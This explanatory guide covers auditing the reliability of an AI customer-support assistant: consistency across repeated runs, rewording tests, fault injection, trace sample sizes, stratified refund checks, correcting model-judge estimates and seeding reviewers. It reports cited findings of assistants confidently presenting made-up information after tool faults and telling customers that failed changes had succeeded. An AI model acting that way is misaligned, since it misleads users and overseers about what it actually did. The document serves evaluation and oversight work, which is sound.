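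Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times per task on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work. Each task received an outcome consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome and 0.36 if four succeed. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A model that always fails also scores 1, so an auditor should report accuracy alongside consistency.

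Differences between runs also complicate tests of how faults affect a system. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks, and two runs without a fault left the test system in the same state only 63.3% of the time. An auditor who compared one normal run with one faulty run could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the fault.

### Rewording the question

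Managers won't all use the auditor's wording. "What did Northwind get back from us in October?" should produce the same total as the original question. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five rewordings of each task. Most of the models they tested handled technical failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repetition, rewording and faults in one test. It used 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and ran each twice under every combination of three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. The lighter rewording changed synonyms, date formats and the order of conditions. The heavier rewording also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The faults included timeouts, limits on the number of calls, and incomplete or outdated results. A program checked the final state of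 the simulated system, so the scores did not depend on a model's judgment.

| Condition | Success rate with Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 96.9% |
| Heavier rewording | 88.1% |
| Heavier rewording and faults | 84.0% |

The test design is more useful to an auditor than the results. Gupta tested only this model and GPT-4o, both now old, and two runs per task give a poor measure of consistency. Gupta also gives 96.9% as the single-run success rate in one place and as the rate at which both runs succeeded in another. The paper's tables don't show a gap as large as the 20–40% by which Gupta claims single-run results overstate reliability.

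Its comparison of faults is even weaker. The assistants succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with limits on calls. Each fault was tested in 80 runs, so the difference is four runs and could be due to chance.

### Breaking the functions on purpose

Fault injection means making a function misbehave in a controlled way. Kraishan compared faults that produced an error message with results that looked normal but were wrong, for instance because a number had changed by 20–60% or an item was missing from a list. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of normal runs, partly because the test system produced some errors of its own. The 58.8% therefore overstates how well they detected wrong values. Telling the model in the prompt to check each result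 did not improve detection.

What the assistant tells the user after a tool fault matters as much as whether it notices the fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended with the assistant confidently presenting made-up information.

The support desk could test four faults:

| Fault in the test copy | What the assistant can reasonably do |
|---|---|
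| `list_refunds` times out | Try again, then say that the total is unavailable |
| `list_refunds` returns two refunds and a count of three | Fetch the missing one |
| `list_refunds` returns $440 in place of $340 | Nothing, unless another record shows the right amount |
| `issue_refund` reports success but pays nothing | Look up the refunds again before confirming the payment |

An auditor shouldn't blame the assistant for missing an error it had no way to notice. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) examined 1,191 runs with a planted false result. One planted fault cancelled a change to a reservation while the function still reported success. Some assistants told the customer that the change had gone through and only then read the unchanged reservation. Across the experiment, there were 44 runs in which the assistant relied on the false result and also received evidence against it at some point.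 In 27 of them, the evidence arrived only after the assistant had first relied on that result, so only the other 17 could be cases of an assistant disregarding evidence it already had.

A fault test also needs a normal run of the same task for comparison, as in Gurram's experiment. The auditor has to confirm that the fault occurred. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 runs because it did not. In some of these runs, the fault did not occur because the assistant never called the function that was supposed to fail. Counting the excluded runs as successful recoveries would have made the models look better than they were.

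### How many live traces to check

The auditor also samples live traces, because prepared questions can't show how the assistant handles what managers really ask. For each trace, the auditor reruns the lookup on the data as it stood at the time, or checks the stored result, and compares the lookup result with the request and the answer.

Suppose the auditor checks n random traces and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, each trace would have a 99% chance of being good, and the chance of n good traces in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, that chance must be at most 5%:

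```text
0.99^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1
```

The auditor therefore needs 299 traces. The same calculation gives 59 traces for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs a sample of 299 traces if none contains an error, 473 if one does, and 628 if two do. The auditor should choose the sample size in advance. An auditor who finds an error in the first 299 traces and keeps adding more until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95% confidence.

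The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, a true error rate of 1% would look like 0.8%, and the auditor would need 373 clean traces.

### A separate sample for refunds

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 sessions in a quarter and pays a refund in 500 of them, and 50 of those refunds are wrong. A sample of 299 sessions would include one or two refunds on average. It would include none 22% of the time and miss every wrong refund 86% of the time. The auditor could then truthfully report an overall error rate below 1% even though one refund in ten is wrong.

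The solution is to make refunds a separate *stratum*, a group with its own sample and error rate. A sample of 50 refunds would almost certainly include a wrong one. To show that fewer than 1% of the 500 are wrong, the auditor would need to check 225 of them and find no errors. That is fewer than 299 because the sample covers so much of the group. With only 500 refunds, comparing them all with the payment records may be simpler.

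Other strata could include emails to customers, sessions in which a policy check refused a call, and questions from trainees. To calculate an overall rate, the auditor weights each stratum by its share of all sessions:

```text
overall rate = 0.995 · (error rate without refunds) + 0.005 · (error rate with refunds)
```

Auditors need similar care with traces that were picked because they looked suspicious. If reviewers read every flagged trace and a random 2% of the rest, each error they find in that 2% represents about 50 errors among the unflagged traces. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do roughly this. A model scores its confidence in each response, and experts check the low-confidence responses plus a random share of the others. Without the random share, the teams wouldn't know how often the high-confidence responses are wrong.

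### Correcting a model judge

A platform may use a model to judge far more traces than people could read. But the share of traces it flags is not the error rate, because the judge misses some bad traces and flags some good ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad traces it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good traces it passes. Suppose these are 0.80 and 0.95, and 4% of 10,000 traces are bad:

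| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 bad traces | 320 | 80 |
| 9,600 good traces | 480 | 9,120 |

The judge flags 800 traces, or 8%, which is twice the true rate. The auditor sees only the 8% and has to work backwards:

```text
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
          = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)
          = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%
```

The formula dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a way to calculate the uncertainty. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a *calibration set* of traces that the judge has also judged. These estimates are uncertain too, which affects the corrected rate:

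```text
variance = [ flagged · (1 − flagged) / traces judged
           + (1 − true)² · specificity · (1 − specificity) / good traces labelled
           + true² · sensitivity · (1 − sensitivity) / bad traces labelled ]
           / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²
```

When errors are rare, the middle term dominates. At a true error rate of 4%, (1 − true)² is 0.92 and true² is 0.0016, so the auditor mainly needs more labelled good traces. With 100 labelled traces of each kind, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 8.6%. Increasing the number of good traces to 600 narrows the interval to about 1.4% to 6.3%.

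People's time may be better spent labelling traces directly than labelling them to correct a judge's estimate. If they labelled 700 random traces and found 28 bad ones, the confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 2.8% to 5.7%. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a benchmark of chatbot answers, and none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone, though a judge did on an easier benchmark. Judges are more useful when they are more accurate and when errors are common. A less accurate judge can still help the support desk choose which traces people should read.

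The correction stays valid even if the calibration set contains a larger share of bad traces than live use does, as long as the judge is equally good at recognising bad traces in both. If the calibration set contains only obvious errors, the auditor will overestimate the judge's sensitivity and report an error rate that is too low.

### Testing the reviewers

Human evaluation was the most common method in the survey by Pan and colleagues. Of the respondents with a deployed or pilot system, 74% used it, while 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The paper's summary describes the 74% as systems that depend primarily on people, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most. Only 31 respondents answered the question, and the survey drew largely on the researchers' own networks and events. The figures still suggest that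 the quality of many evaluations depends on reviewers whose own error rate may be unknown.

An auditor can measure that rate by *seeding*, which means planting bad cases in the reviewers' normal work, and counting how many they catch. At the support desk, these might be a duplicate refund, a payment to the wrong Northwind, and a total that leaves out the last page. The host application must block the seeded payments even if a reviewer approves them, and the auditor must leave seeded cases out of the live error rate. Reviewers can know that seeding takes place, but not when. Seeded cases should be rare, so that reviewers don't look harder than usual.

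If an auditor seeds 50 incorrect refunds and a manager catches 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Using copies of real past mistakes makes the test more realistic, but the estimate still applies only to the kinds of error the auditor thought to include.

Model judges need the same test. In the block-planning experiment, GPT-4 also judged 100 plans, of which 45 were invalid. It accepted 38 of the invalid plans. An auditor who checked only for false alarms would have thought it an excellent judge, because it rejected only one of the 55 valid plans. Overall, it rejected 8% of the plans, the same share as the judge in the earlier example flagged, but the true rate was 45% rather than the 4% in that example.

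### After a change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the platform switches to a new model in December, the 299 clean traces from November no longer support a claim about current answers. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept running older models alongside new ones because the new models could break its existing workflows.

Before a release, the auditor can run the same questions on the old and new versions and compare the answers one by one. A new model might correct ten answers and get ten others wrong, leaving the average unchanged. Changes to a prompt, a function description or a policy rule need the same comparison. If several things change at once, the auditor should record them all. Samani and Atkeson mention a system of assistants that controlled 3D printers and moved to a new machine. The assistants' documentation changed at the same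 time, so either change could have caused a difference in performance.

A model provider may update a model without changing its name. An auditor can detect this by running a small set of questions every week, provided the auditor keeps some of them secret from the developers, who may otherwise gradually tune the prompt to them.

### Errors an audit can miss

Managers may start using the assistant differently after an audit. If the audit covered questions about refund totals, it provides no evidence of how reliably the assistant answers December's questions about late deliveries, even if the software hasn't changed. The auditor can compare the functions called each month with those in the audited sample and extend the audit when they differ.

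Reviewers do not always agree on whether an answer is correct. For example, two experienced managers might disagree about whether "Northwind seems satisfied" is a fair summary of its tickets. The auditor can report how often reviewers disagree, but should not count those cases as correct. Some errors become visible only much later. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed learned about its insurance approval assistant's mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

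Some failures are also too rare to measure by sampling. An auditor would need about three million sessions without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the assistant leaks a customer's records in fewer than one session in a million, and a platform can't wait for that many. For these failures, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that blocks the error whatever the model produces. The auditor then tests the mechanism, for example by trying to send records to an address that the host application should reject.

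### Internal or independent auditors?

Internal auditors know the platform and its customers. They can see personal data without sending it to another company, and they can repeat a test the same day a developer changes a prompt. But they may share the developers' assumptions about what could go wrong, especially if they helped write the policy rules. They may also face pressure to approve a release.

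Independent auditors can choose cases that the developers didn't anticipate, which can change the result greatly. For example, Claude Code's auto mode missed far more bad actions in an outside team's test than in Anthropic's own, although the two tests also differed in other ways. But outsiders need more time to learn what a correct refund looks like, and they depend on the platform for access. If the platform pays them and decides what they may publish, they are only partly independent.

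A support desk could have its own staff run the prepared questions and weekly samples, and bring in an outsider once a year or before the assistant first pays refunds. The outsider should write some new questions, seed some bad calls and choose the live traces. To prevent anyone from altering the chosen traces, the platform can first give the outsider the latest hash from its log. The outsider then picks entries at random and checks that they still match the hash chain.
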